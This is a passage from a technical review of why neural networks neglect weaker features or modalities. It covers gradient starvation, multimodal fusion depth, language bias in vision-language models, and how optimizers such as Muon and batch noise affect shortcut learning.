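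The final solution therefore depends on what the network learned first. A linearized network with weight decay would reach the same solution from any starting point, so the 2021 theorem on gradient starvation can't explain this result. The experiment also suggests a limit to starvation. The slab-trained network already classified the data correctly, so most residual weights should have been small, yet the linear coordinate gained influence. Shah and colleagues suggest that the remaining training loss may have been enough to cause this.

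### How small a contribution could the test miss?

In the first linear model, randomizing the stronger feature gave 50 percent accuracy even though the weaker one supplied a fifth of the logit. AUC is more sensitive and would be about 0.8 in that case, because the weaker feature still improves the ranking.

This advantage shrinks when the stronger feature's contribution varies between examples. Suppose the digit contributes 10 or −10 to the logit, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and the vehicle contributes 0.2 or −0.2. Randomizing the digit then gives an AUC of about 0.53. Several of the MNIST–CIFAR networks had an average AUC of 0.53, although chance could also explain some of the excess over 0.5. The results rule out a large contribution from the vehicle but not one of 1 or 2 percent. In the two-path model, the weaker path supplied 1.6 percent of the output, so the test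 can't distinguish suppression that severe from complete neglect.

Universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors when added to almost any input, provide more evidence. On MNIST–CIFAR, 99.3 percent of the perturbation fell on the digit's pixels, and on the linear and 5-slab data, 99.6 percent fell on the linear coordinate. This again shows that the network relied overwhelmingly on the simple part, but it doesn't prove that the network learned nothing about the others.

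### Do networks still represent the part they ignore?

Hermann and Lampinen measured how well features could be decoded from a network, rather than how much the network used them. Their images show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and researchers can make any two of these properties correlate perfectly. The properties occupy the same pixels, unlike the cues in the joined images. A linear decoder could read colour best from untrained networks, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was still more decodable than shape after training. Shape was likewise still more decodable than texture when those two predicted the label. This held for AlexNet, an early image network, and ResNet-50.

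When networks favoured shape over texture, texture became less decodable in one layer than it had been before training. The same happened to shape when networks favoured colour. Such a decline doesn't require competition between predictive features, because when only one property was related to the label, the other two also became less decodable, though they stayed above chance. Gradient starvation alone would leave a neglected feature about as decodable as it was before training, so the decline probably has another cause, such as weight decay or the network reusing the same units for the feature it learns.

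A researcher who compares only the overall similarity of networks' internal representations could also miss a hard feature that a network has learned. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had representations most similar to those of networks trained on the easy one alone.

Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an 18-layer network, starting from small weights, on images that each joined a digit to a CIFAR picture. They used all ten classes of each, and in training each digit always appeared with the same class of picture. To test what could be decoded from the network, they periodically fitted a new linear layer to its last hidden layer, using images with random pairings. The new layer identified the digit about 99 percent of the time but the picture at most about 45 percent of the time, where chance is 10 percent. The same training procedure on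 the pictures alone gave about 90 percent accuracy on them.

Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that features learned from digits may be more useful than random features for classifying pictures, so a score of 45 percent doesn't mean that the network had half learned the pictures from the joined task. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, because networks trained only on digits also provided some information about clothing and vehicles. Convolutional networks apply the same filters to both halves of an image, so edge detectors learned from digits can respond to pictures too.

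Later training made the pictures harder to decode. Between epochs 64 and 256, accuracy fell by about 8 points when the new layer had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy didn't fall, but the new layer needed weights about 50 times as large. The pictures' signal was still there but had become very small compared with the digit's. Whether a feature counts as decodable can therefore depend on how large the decoder's weights are allowed to be.

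This fits their theory that features which grow early come to dominate the network during long training. With ordinary initial weights, the decline was about 6 points, but it was less certain. When 5 percent of the training digits could be mismatched with their pictures, the late decline disappeared, although the network still favoured the digit.

### Networks that learned the vehicle

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, reports networks that use the vehicle in MNIST–CIFAR, but it found the same neglect under ordinary training. Replacing each digit with one from the other class while keeping the label caused almost 100 percent error, whereas replacing the vehicle changed nothing. Training with Muon didn't lead the network to use the vehicle either.

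The networks that used the vehicle came from a different procedure, which trains many four-layer fully connected networks in sequence. After each round, it finds the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix except the last. It then removes these directions, and those from all earlier rounds, from the weights and gradients of the next network. The first networks detected whole digits, and later ones finer details. Eventually so little of the digit signal was left that the networks relied on the vehicle, and replacing it caused more than 70 percent error.

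This agrees with Shah and colleagues' control, in which networks learned the complex parts once the simple part was gone. The thesis removes the digit from the network's available directions instead of from the image. It doesn't show that a network would eventually learn the vehicle under ordinary training.

The thesis also measured decodability, using a linear decoder that combined the middle layers of five networks. The decoder identified the vehicle with 65.1 percent accuracy in early rounds and 69.3 percent in late ones. The late figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the improvement may be small. Without a comparison with untrained networks, we can't tell from the 65.1 percent whether ordinary training had taught the networks anything about vehicles. According to the thesis, the decoder's large size may have raised both scores.

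The procedure did not carry over to larger image networks. When the thesis tested how well their features transferred to a different set of images, a group of networks trained this way scored 30.4 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for a group of ordinary networks with different random starting weights.

### What would distinguish the theories?

In the basic joined datasets, the simple part is much easier to learn and perfectly predictive. Gradient starvation and the compression account both predict that networks will favour it. The maximum-margin account predicts the same when the simple part gives a larger margin for the same weight norm.

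The parts are also independent within each class, since any 0 can appear with any car. Researchers can therefore randomize one part without altering the other, but the images lack the correlations and overlap found in ordinary photographs, where changing an animal's texture can also change its apparent shape.

A better design would first measure the vehicle's contribution more precisely, by keeping the digit image fixed, replacing only the vehicle and recording the change in each image's logit. In the example where the vehicle contributes 0.2 or −0.2, every replacement changes the logit by 0.4. The variation between digits cancels out, so even this small contribution would be easy to detect. Repeating the measurement during training would show whether the contribution was growing, shrinking or fixed.

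Dimming the digits would separate complexity from signal strength, because Shah and colleagues' measure of simplicity doesn't depend on a feature's magnitude. Theories based on signal strength predict that the network will switch to the vehicle once the digit is faint enough. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adapts Hermann and Lampinen's images to scenes with several objects. As its title indicates, position also affects what networks represent, so the design should vary which half of the image contains the digit.

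Experiments should also vary the share of images in which the digit contradicts the label, using both fresh and repeated training images. If reduced residual weights only slow learning, a network trained on fresh images should eventually learn the vehicle, taking up to about 25 times as long when 1 percent are exceptions. If memorization makes the delay permanent, networks should fail to learn it mainly when trained repeatedly on the same exceptions, and larger networks should fail more often.

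None of these changes isolates the residual weights. To isolate them, researchers could train a network on the vehicles alone and record each example's residual weight at every step, then train a second network on the joined images using the recorded values in place of its own. If gradient starvation causes the neglect, the second network should learn the vehicle about as quickly as the first. If it still fails to learn the vehicle, the neglect must have another cause, such as the digit determining which hidden units are active.

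## Why does joint training neglect one modality?

The digit and the vehicle in a joined image pass through the same filters. Many practical networks instead take two kinds of input, or modalities, such as video and sound, and process each with its own encoder. In late fusion, the network combines the modalities just before its output. Each modality then has its own path, as in the two-path calculation, where the weaker path ended with almost no weight.

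Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that a jointly trained network often does worse than one that uses a single modality, even though it should do at least as well because it could ignore the other. They trained late-fusion networks on colour frames, sound and optical flow (an estimate of the motion between frames) from Kinetics, a collection of video clips showing 400 human actions.

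| Inputs | Joint network | Best single modality |
|---|---|---|
| Colour frames and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (colour frames) |
| Colour frames and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (colour frames) |
| Optical flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (colour frames) |

Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a network is neglecting a modality, because relying too much on a poor modality can also lower accuracy. A network can neglect one modality and still be more accurate than it would be with either modality alone.

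### Different rates of overfitting

The joint networks almost always had higher training accuracy than the best single-modality network, but lower validation accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore blame overfitting. A late-fusion network for frames and sound has nearly twice as many parameters as one for frames alone, and its modalities overfit at different rates. Sound overfitted most, and a network trained on sound alone reached only 19.7 percent accuracy. No single stopping time suits both encoders, and stopping early tended to leave the colour-frame encoder undertrained.

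One remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss, alongside the loss for the combined prediction. It weights each loss by how well that part of the network generalizes. If the validation loss falls by G over some stretch of training, while the gap between validation and training loss grows by O, the weight is proportional to G/O². For example, if G is 0.4 and O is 0.2 for a video's frames, and G is 0.1 and O is 0.5 for its sound, the ratios are 10 and 0.4, so the loss for the frames gets 25 times the weight of the loss for the sound.

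On Kinetics, the measured weights were 0.630 for colour frames, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the combined prediction. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent, or to 75.8 percent when the researchers recalculated the weights during training. Sound was therefore useful once the network learned less from it directly.

Joint training can outperform either modality alone. On a subset of AudioSet, whose labels are sound events, sound alone scored 29.1, colour frames alone scored 22.1 and ordinary joint training scored 36.5. Gradient-Blending raised the joint training score only to 37.8.

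### How the fusion layer sets the delay

Deep linear networks can learn one modality long before another, and the length of the delay depends on where the network combines its inputs. Overfitting can't explain such a delay when training data is plentiful.

Suppose the correct output is x_A + x_B, where x_A has a standard deviation of 2, x_B has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Each input passes through its own path of two balanced weights, whose products, w_A and w_B, start at 0.001. Training minimizes squared error. At first, w_A grows exponentially at a rate of 2(4 + 2ρ) and w_B at 2(1 + 2ρ). The network soon fits as much of the output as it can from x_A alone. After that, w_B grows at a rate of only 2(1 − ρ²), because x_A already accounts for the part of x_B that correlates with it.

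| Correlation (ρ) | Time to learn x_A | Further time to learn x_B | Weight on x_A in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.45 |

These are approximations for small starting weights. During the unimodal phase, when the network uses only one modality, the weight on x_A differs from its correct value of 1 because it includes part of x_B's contribution. Correlation between the inputs can also shorten this phase. If both inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the correct output is 2x_A + x_B, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 shortens the phase from 1.7 to 0.6, because x_B then starts growing almost as fast as x_A.

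Early fusion removes this second delay. If both inputs feed the same hidden units, learning x_A also enlarges the units' outgoing weights, so the gradient for x_B's incoming weights is large even while those incoming weights are still small.

In a deeper network, suppose each modality passes through k weights of its own before fusion, and the stronger modality has already raised the shared weights to 1. If each of the weaker modality's own weights has size b and the remaining error is held at 1, then

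db/dt = b^(k−1).

The next table gives the time for b to grow from 0.01 to 1 in a network with four layers of weights.

| Separate weights per modality (k) | Time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 99 |
| 4 | 5,000 |

Later fusion thus lengthens the unimodal phase. The phase can become permanent when the network has enough parameters to fit every training example from the stronger modality alone. With 100 examples and 200 independent inputs in that modality, a linear network can fit every label, including any noise. No error then remains from which to learn to use the weaker modality, and predictions on new examples suffer. With 10,000 examples, the network can't fit every label from the stronger modality alone, and the remaining error eventually leads it to use the weaker one. These conclusions for linear networks extend to nonlinear ones only in certain settings.

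Experiments on fusion depth support the same conclusion but don't isolate the mechanism. In *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020) built a network that could combine sound and vision at different layers. Combining them in the first layer gave the best performance and the greatest robustness to added noise. On Kinetics, combining frames and sound midway through the network raised accuracy by 1.4 points over late fusion. But the mid-fusion network also had 37 percent fewer parameters, so Wang and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence of overfitting.

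### When random weights choose the winner

In the linear example, the data determine which input the network learns first. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modality Competition* that random starting weights can determine this instead.

The data have K classes and two modalities, and each class has its own pattern in each modality. In each modality, most examples contain a strong version of their class's pattern and a few weaker patterns from other classes. The class's own pattern is too faint to identify the class in a small share of examples, μ₁ for modality 1 and μ₂ for modality 2. The network has a separate group of hidden units for each class and modality. It adds their outputs with fixed weights and trains on cross-entropy.

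A network trained on one modality fits all the training examples and has a test error close to μ₁ or μ₂, depending on the modality. The jointly trained network also fits every training example, but with a probability that approaches 1 as K grows, one of its two encoders has a test error of at least 1/K when used alone. Either encoder can fail this way, and the probability isn't negligible even for the modality with the much stronger signal.

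Huang and colleagues mistakenly describe this error of 1/K, where K is the number of classes, as almost random guessing. With 100 classes, 1/K is 1 percent, whereas random guessing is wrong 99 percent of the time. The bound is consistent with an encoder that fails on only one class. Their proof also treats each class separately, so a network could learn one class from images and another from text.

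The joint network's test error is approximately p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the fractions of examples in which each modality's pattern is faint. If patterns are faint in 2 percent of examples in modality 1 and 6 percent in modality 2, and modality 1 wins 70 percent of the time, the joint network's error is about 3.2 percent. A network trained on modality 1 alone would have an error of about 2 percent. The joint network does worse because it sometimes learns the worse modality for a class.

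The winner emerges early. Let Γ be the best match between a class's pattern in one modality and any hidden unit in that modality's group for the class. While Γ is small, it follows approximately

dΓ/dt = A·Γ^(q−1),

where A reflects the strength of the pattern. The exponent q is at least 3 and comes from the activation function, a ReLU with a smooth curve near zero. For q = 3, a small head start grows rapidly, as in the earlier example of competing attention heads. Suppose the image pattern has A = 2 and starts at Γ = 0.01, while the text pattern has A = 1 and starts at 0.025. Text reaches 1 at t = 39, when images are still at 0.045, even though the image signal is twice as strong.

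The result depends on this smoothed activation. With ordinary ReLU units and fixed output weights, an active unit's Γ would grow at a constant rate, so a head start wouldn't compound. Huang and colleagues state that their theory adapts easily to trained output weights. Training the output weights would add another way for the weights to reinforce each other.

The random initial weights determine which modality the network learns first, but they don't prevent it from learning the other later. In the proof, the loss falls once the network has learned one modality, and the other stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. The proof therefore depends on shrinking errors as well as the initial weights, so it isn't a full alternative to gradient starvation.

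### Encoders that learn less together

Low accuracy from the combined network doesn't show how much each encoder has learned. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (Du, Teng and colleagues, 2023) measured this by freezing each encoder and training a new linear classifier on its features. The experiments used VGG-Sound, a set of videos labelled by sound, and UCF101, a set of videos of human actions. The table includes OGM-GE, a method that adjusts each modality's gradients during training.

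| Training | VGG-Sound, frames | VGG-Sound, sound | UCF101, frames | UCF101, optical flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One modality alone | 23.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Joint, linear fusion | 15.6% | 43.4% | 75.7% | 48.1% |
| Gradient-Blending | 17.7% | 43.9% | 74.9% | 44.5% |
| OGM-GE | 15.6% | 42.0% | 73.5% | 65.0% |

Every encoder did worse after joint training, and the weaker modality on each dataset lost the most. Du and colleagues call this modality laziness. It meets the strict definition of feature suppression, since the same encoder learns more when the other modality is absent.

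Their theorem explains the loss by assuming that a network learns its most reliable features first and stops once it has fitted the training set. Suppose a network needs 5 features to fit the training set from video alone and 8 from sound alone. A joint network then learns at most 5, while two separately trained networks learn 13 between them. Because the theorem assumes the order of learning and the stopping point, it shows the harm that laziness does but doesn't establish that gradient descent produces laziness.

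Training the encoders separately also has a disadvantage. For certain sounds, the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two single-modality networks' accuracies, probably because the joint network had learned features that depend on both inputs. To choose between the approaches, Du and colleagues suggest comparing a linear classifier on two separately trained encoders with the average of the separate networks' predictions. If the classifier does better, combining the features matters, and they recommend joint training in which each encoder also learns to imitate its separately trained counterpart. Otherwise, they recommend combining the separate networks' predictions.

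### Starvation, overfitting or chance?

Joint training might neglect one modality because the other reduces the errors it learns from, because the two overfit at different rates, or because random starting weights give the other a lead. An experiment with duplicated inputs distinguishes the effect of random starting weights from the other two explanations.

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, trained networks with one branch per modality and connections that pass information between the branches. To measure how much each branch relied on the other, they replaced the information arriving from the other branch with its average over the training set and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. In a network for recognizing hand gestures, the branch for colour images lost 63 percent of its accuracy without information from the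 depth images, while the depth branch lost only 1 percent without information from the colour images. They measured the imbalance as the difference between the two drops, which is 0.62 here.

The researchers then gave both branches the same input, so neither copy could be more informative, easier to learn or quicker to overfit. Individual networks still often relied mostly on one branch, but the imbalance averaged about zero over repeated runs. This is good evidence that chance can make a network favor one branch, although the randomness may come from the order of the training examples as well as the starting weights.

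With two different inputs, the average imbalance shifted from zero to about 0.3 on pairs of coloured and grey digits, 0.1 on front and rear views of objects, and 0.4 on hand gestures. Chance alone can't produce that shift, so the properties of the modalities matter too. The results with duplicated inputs are less informative about how a lead becomes lasting, because starvation could enlarge a lead that began by chance.

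Wu and colleagues attribute the shift to differences in learning speed. To measure the speed of a group of weights, they divide the squared length of its gradient by the squared length of the weights and sum the results over training. They then compare the speed of the weights that bring in the other modality with that of the branch's own weights. The imbalance in speed followed nearly the same distribution as the imbalance in reliance. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove that speed is the cause, because a branch that relies on the other modality will usually have received larger updates from it.

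They also tried temporarily giving a branch only average information from the other modality when its own fell behind, so that it had to learn from its own input. On the digits, where colour was a shortcut that mostly failed at test time, this raised accuracy from 45.3 to 91.0 percent. On the object views, it raised accuracy from 90.1 to 91.4 percent, but choosing the branch at random worked equally well. The gain on hand gestures was within the variation between runs. Without the intervention, joint training still beat the best single modality on objects and gestures, although the networks favoured one modality.

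A penalty on the sum of absolute weights worsened the imbalance on the object views, possibly because such a penalty favours putting all the weight on one path, as in the diagonal linear networks discussed earlier.

Telling starvation apart from overfitting requires other evidence, which differs between datasets. On Kinetics, Wang and colleagues gave the frames, the sound and the combined prediction separate, equally weighted losses, so the encoder for frames had an error signal that sound couldn't reduce. If starvation of that encoder were the whole problem, accuracy should have recovered to at least 72.6 percent. It was 70.8 percent, lower than with ordinary joint training, while reducing the weight on sound gave 74.7 percent, which favours overfitting as the explanation.

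Du and colleagues tracked the encoders during joint training on VGG-Sound and UCF101, and the weaker encoder was far worse than its separately trained counterpart throughout. This suggests starvation rather than overfitting, because an encoder that had merely overfitted should have done well at some point and then declined. Gradient-Blending, which is designed to correct overfitting, also left most of the gap.

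The two mechanisms can work together, because a sound encoder that memorizes training examples leaves the frame encoder less to learn from. If researchers trained only on fresh examples, any remaining neglect would have to come from starvation, chance or the structure of the network.

### What happens early in training

Later studies also suggest that the outcome is settled early. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) uses stereo images and multiple views of the same scene, so neither source is more informative or quicker to learn. Even so, early training strongly affected whether networks combined the sources well. The paper concludes that analyses of the limit of training are irrelevant to deep networks that combine modalities. That is too strong as a general claim, but the finding does weaken the case for applying the maximum-margin account to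 such networks.

*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) makes a similar comparison to Du and colleagues, using systems that detect defects in colour and depth images. It estimates how much a network is learning by using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to its weights. By this measure, colour and depth were similar when trained alone, but one suppressed the other in joint training. Blurring the input images early in training also did damage that longer training couldn't repair. These results support suppression and a lasting effect of early training, but any of the three explanations could account for the reduced Fisher information.

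If the starting point matters, training each modality alone for a while should help. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) varied how long the sound and vision encoders trained separately before joint training. The information available only from sound and vision together didn't keep increasing with more separate training, so the method searches for the peak before switching to joint training. This may help explain why earlier attempts at separate training, including the one on Kinetics, brought no improvement.

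Shared units are another explanation, not covered by the three above. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a modality to fusion-layer units that respond to several modalities at once, and to networks' tendency to use few directions. Training the failing encoder to imitate the surviving one reduced this mixing and prevented the collapse. A new output layer may not be able to undo the mixing, as with the units that responded to both skin lesions and coloured patches.

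### Do vision-language models neglect images for the same reason?

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often give the answer that the text makes likely even when the image shows something else. Researchers call this language bias. It resembles modality neglect, but the training history is usually different. Developers commonly attach an image encoder to a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, which gives language a large advantage before the model processes its first image.

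Starvation could still occur in the training that follows. Suppose the image is contributing nothing yet. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 95 percent from the text alone, the residual weight is at most about 0.05. If that probability is 20 percent, the weight is 0.8, sixteen times as large. Examples the model can already predict from the text would therefore do little to train it to use images.

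*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) selects training data by how much the image helps the model's predictions. Training on this much smaller selection reduced language bias and improved performance compared with training on the full dataset, which fits this account. Starvation isn't the only possible explanation, however, because discarding examples the model can answer from the text alone also removes examples that reward it for ignoring the image.

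Other recent studies examine models after training. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, trace language bias through four stages of a model's processing and attribute it to the language model's statistical expectations. On this account, the bias comes from earlier text training, a cause that none of the theories of joint training describes. *Tri-PvP* (2026) gives conflicting evidence to models that handle text, images and sound, then trains linear classifiers to detect the resulting bias from the models' internal activations. Bias towards images or text was easy to decode, often from early layers, while bias towards sound was harder to decode. In Gemma 4 the signal strengthened through the middle and later layers, whereas in Qwen2.5 it nearly reached full strength within the first few. These results locate the bias inside the models but can't show whether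 one modality deprived another of gradient during training.

The current evidence therefore supports a similar outcome in vision-language models, where the lead more likely comes from a pretrained language model. It is not yet known whether starvation then preserves that lead. Researchers could test this by training the same image encoder with two language models, one of which has never learned to guess the answers from the questions, and comparing the gradients that reach the encoder on identical examples.

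## Which assumptions do the predictions need, and do they hold in practice?

Most theories of feature suppression assume that training starts from small random weights, but a pretrained language model can begin training on images when it is already much better at using text. The theories differ in their other assumptions and in their predictions.

| Theory | Main assumptions | Predicted outcome |
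|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation, 2018 theorem | Cross-entropy; one hidden layer whose units each respond to one class; one feature rarer than the other | Low confidence on examples with only the rare feature |
| Gradient starvation, 2021 theorem | Cross-entropy with weight decay; linearized regime; overlapping features of unequal strength | Smaller response to the weaker feature at the optimum |
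| Deep linear networks | Squared error; small, aligned starting weights; uncorrelated inputs | Stronger modes first, but no lasting neglect |
| Maximum margin | Separable training data; logistic loss without weight decay; unlimited training | Shortcut use when exceptions are cheap to memorize |
| XOR with a linear shortcut | Logistic loss; small starting weights; very large fresh batches; vanishing minority fraction | Shortcut first, with the core feature suppressed for the period the proof covers |
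| Compression | The learner minimizes total description length | Choice of feature depends on the amount of data |

Most theories that describe training over time also assume plain gradient descent, often with a learning rate so small that mini-batch noise averages out.

### Optimizers that learn every direction at once

Gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon aims to remove these differences in size by replacing the gradient, whose singular value decomposition is U·S·Vᵀ, with U·Vᵀ. This keeps the directions but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. In practice, Muon approximates this step and applies it to a running average of recent gradients. Theorists study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which uses the exact decomposition and no running average.

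*To Use or not to Use Muon* works out what this does to a two-layer linear network. Under ordinary gradient descent, the growth of a mode's two weights, g and h, depends on their current size and on the remaining error. Spectral gradient descent makes both weights grow at a rate of 1 until the mode reaches its correct strength, s. From a start near zero, g = h = t, so the mode's current strength, u = g·h, is

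u(t) = min(t², s).

All modes grow together, and a mode of strength s finishes growing at time √s. With strengths of 3 and 1, the weaker mode finishes first, at t = 1, and the stronger one at t = 1.73. The long plateaus disappear because the speed of growth no longer depends on the size of the weights.

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) finds the same contrast in a one-layer linear model whose classes differ in size. Gradient descent learns the directions of common classes fastest, while spectral gradient descent learns all of them at the same rate. Both reach the same final weights, so in this model spectral gradient descent's advantage on rare classes lasts only until training converges.

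They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which each digit had its usual colour in 99 percent of images. In these images, the directions of greatest variation encode colour, and directions with less variation encode the digit's shape. Muon and two related optimizers, which rescale the gradient in other ways, reached near-perfect accuracy on majority images, but Muon did better on minority images, especially early in training.

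The opposite can happen when the shortcut is the weaker feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, each digit image also contained a pixel whose position identified the digit. When the researchers moved the pixel to another digit's position, the network trained with SGD mostly classified the image by shape, and the one trained with Muon mostly classified it by the pixel. A brighter pixel still favoured Muon when only 90 or 95 percent of training images contained the pixel. A new linear layer could decode both features perfectly from either network, so the optimizer had changed which feature the output relied on.

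These brightness comparisons used each network's peak accuracy during training on images where the pixel was absent or misleading. Finding that peak requires knowing which feature is spurious. The connection to the theory is also an analogy, because the paper assumes strength curves for the digit and the pixel rather than deriving them from the network.

Equal learning speeds under Muon can reduce suppression only when the competing features lie in different singular directions of the gradient. In the earlier two-path model with inputs of 1 and 0.5, spectral gradient descent grows both paths equally until each has a weight of 2/3. The weaker feature then supplies a third of the output, compared with 1.6 percent under gradient descent. If the two inputs instead feed the same hidden units, the gradient has only one singular direction, which contains both features in the ratio 1 to 0.5. Muon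 can't separate them, and the weaker feature supplies a fifth of the output.

The limit in the maximum-margin account can depend on the optimizer. Vasudeva and colleagues cite proofs that, in linear models, Adam approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to its largest single weight. For the same two features, that classifier has equal weights, so the weaker feature again supplies a third. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites proofs that Muon maximizes the margin relative to the largest singular value of the classifier's weight matrix. With one logit, that matrix has a single row and its largest singular value is the length of that row, so the limit is the same as for gradient descent.

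Learning features in sequence can be useful too. In another experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, a linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. It learned a shared representation that worked on the other 35 when trained with SGD, but failed on them when trained with spectral gradient descent, even though it fitted the 14 equally well. A small transformer showed a similar contrast on number sequences, but SGD lost its advantage when the researchers switched to cross-entropy or added layer normalization. *Muon Learns Facts Better* reports that speeding up the component learned later helps in its setting, but also cautions that removing simplicity bias doesn't always improve generalization.

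### Does mini-batch noise favour the core feature?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* claims that full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, favours shortcuts, while mini-batch descent favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that mini-batch descent learns the shortcut first, but their result describes a different stage of training and measures something different.

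The game-theory paper assumes squared error and a network that already contains two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. It treats each example as a player with two strategies, core and shortcut, named for the subnetwork that the example's gradient mainly trains. The payoff is the reduction in the example's own loss. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads, and examples also switch strategies at random with a small probability.

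Let w_c and w_s measure how much training the core and shortcut subnetworks have received, and let γ, between 0 and 1, measure how much each strategy affects the other subnetwork. The remaining errors under the two strategies are

E_c = 1 + γ·w_s − w_c and E_s = 1 − w_s − γ·w_c.

If a share x of examples use the core strategy, the full-batch payoffs are E_c·[x − γ(1 − x)] for the core and E_s·[γx + 1 − x] for the shortcut. Each strategy does best when most examples use it. For γ = 0.5, w_c = 0 and w_s = 0.2, the core strategy has the higher payoff only when at least 66 percent of examples use it. Random switching would therefore have to convert about that share at once to leave the all-shortcut state, but only 34 percent to leave the all-core state. When switching is rare, the system spends almost all its time in the all-shortcut state as a result.

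Mini-batches change this because an example's payoff depends only on its own batch. In the same illustration, a batch containing only core-strategy examples has a payoff of 1.1, while batches of shortcut-strategy examples have a payoff of 0.8. Converting a single batch can now be enough for the core strategy to start spreading, however large the dataset is. The theorem requires E_c to be larger than E_s, so the shortcut subnetwork must already have received some training. It therefore doesn't contradict a proof that networks learn the shortcut first. In the paper's experiments, networks also learned colour quickly and came to rely mainly on the digit later.

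The theorem's time scale is a more serious problem. The theorem takes training time to infinity before taking the rate of random switching to zero, so even extremely unlikely batches eventually occur. With 60,000 examples, the chance that 128 particular examples all fall into the same batch of 128 is about 1 in 10³⁹³. The theorem also places no condition on the learning rate, but at a small enough learning rate, batch noise averages out over any fixed period of training and both methods follow nearly the same path.

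The full-batch theorem also appears to contain a sign error. Its printed condition limits how far the core subnetwork's training can exceed the shortcut's, but the payoffs require a limit on the shortcut's lead. With γ = 0.1, w_c = 0 and w_s = 0.9, the printed condition holds, but the core strategy has the higher payoff once about 16 percent of examples use it. So in this model, full-batch training can also favour the core feature once the network has learned the shortcut well.

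LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, by contrast, covers a limited number of steps and requires batches of at least about d·log⁶(d)/θ² examples, where d is the number of inputs and θ is the size of the starting weights. With d = 100 and θ = 0.01, that is a million examples even without the logarithmic factor. Batches this large remove most of the noise that the game-theory paper relies on, so the theorem provides little evidence about whether noise helps.

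The papers also define shortcuts differently. In the XOR model, the shortcut is a fixed input, whereas the game-theory paper defines it by the trained network's errors on pairs of examples. That paper measures shortcut bias as the average of two error rates: how often the network gives different answers to examples that share the core feature but differ in the shortcut, and how often it gives the same answer to examples that share the shortcut but differ in the core feature.

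The game-theory paper tests its claim on Colored MNIST, with colour matching the label in 90 percent of images. Training with the full batch and with mini-batches of 128 both reached 100 percent training accuracy. The examples' gradients clustered mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit class after mini-batch training. On test images with the same correlation, accuracy was 97.1 percent with the full batch and 98.1 percent with mini-batches. Colour alone gives only 90 percent, so both networks must have used shape. Even if every error fell on an image whose colour did not match its label, accuracy on those images would be 71 percent with the full batch and 81 percent with mini-batches.

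In further runs, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The effect of image noise fits the earlier account of memorization. The effect of batch size is harder to interpret because smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, so gradient noise may not be the cause. The paper acknowledges that its model corresponds only approximately to mini-batch training.

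### Starting weights and the two regimes

Large starting weights can fit the labels with small proportional changes, which keeps a network close to the linearized regime. Small weights have to grow many times over, which takes it into the feature-learning regime. The two-path model can show the effect of this change on suppression if each path has a second copy, with the same starting weights, whose output is subtracted. The output then starts at zero whatever the size of the weights. If every weight starts at α, the two products during training are

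w₁ = 2α²·sinh(k) and w₂ = 2α²·sinh(k/2),

where k increases from zero until the margin, w₁ + 0.5·w₂, reaches 1.

| Starting weight (α) | Growth of the stronger path's weights | Weaker feature's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.002 times | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 times | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 0.5% |

In this illustration, the linearized regime gives the same split as a model with no hidden layer, and the feature-learning regime nearly eliminates the weaker feature. The experimental evidence is less clear. Shah and colleagues found complete reliance on the simple feature across a hundredfold range of starting weights, and Morwani and colleagues found neglect in both regimes. A hundredfold range may not move a network from one regime to the other, because the regime also depends on the network's width and output scaling.

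Theories and experiments also often use unusually small starting weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar require θ to be much smaller than 1/log^(5C)(d), where C is a large constant. Even with C = 1, this bound is about 0.0005 for 100 inputs, though their simulations used θ = 0.01. In the experiment with digits and pixels, all weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas a common rule for ReLU networks would give 0.47 in the first layer and 0.08 in the second. SGD's preference for the stronger feature might therefore be weaker with ordinary starting weights.

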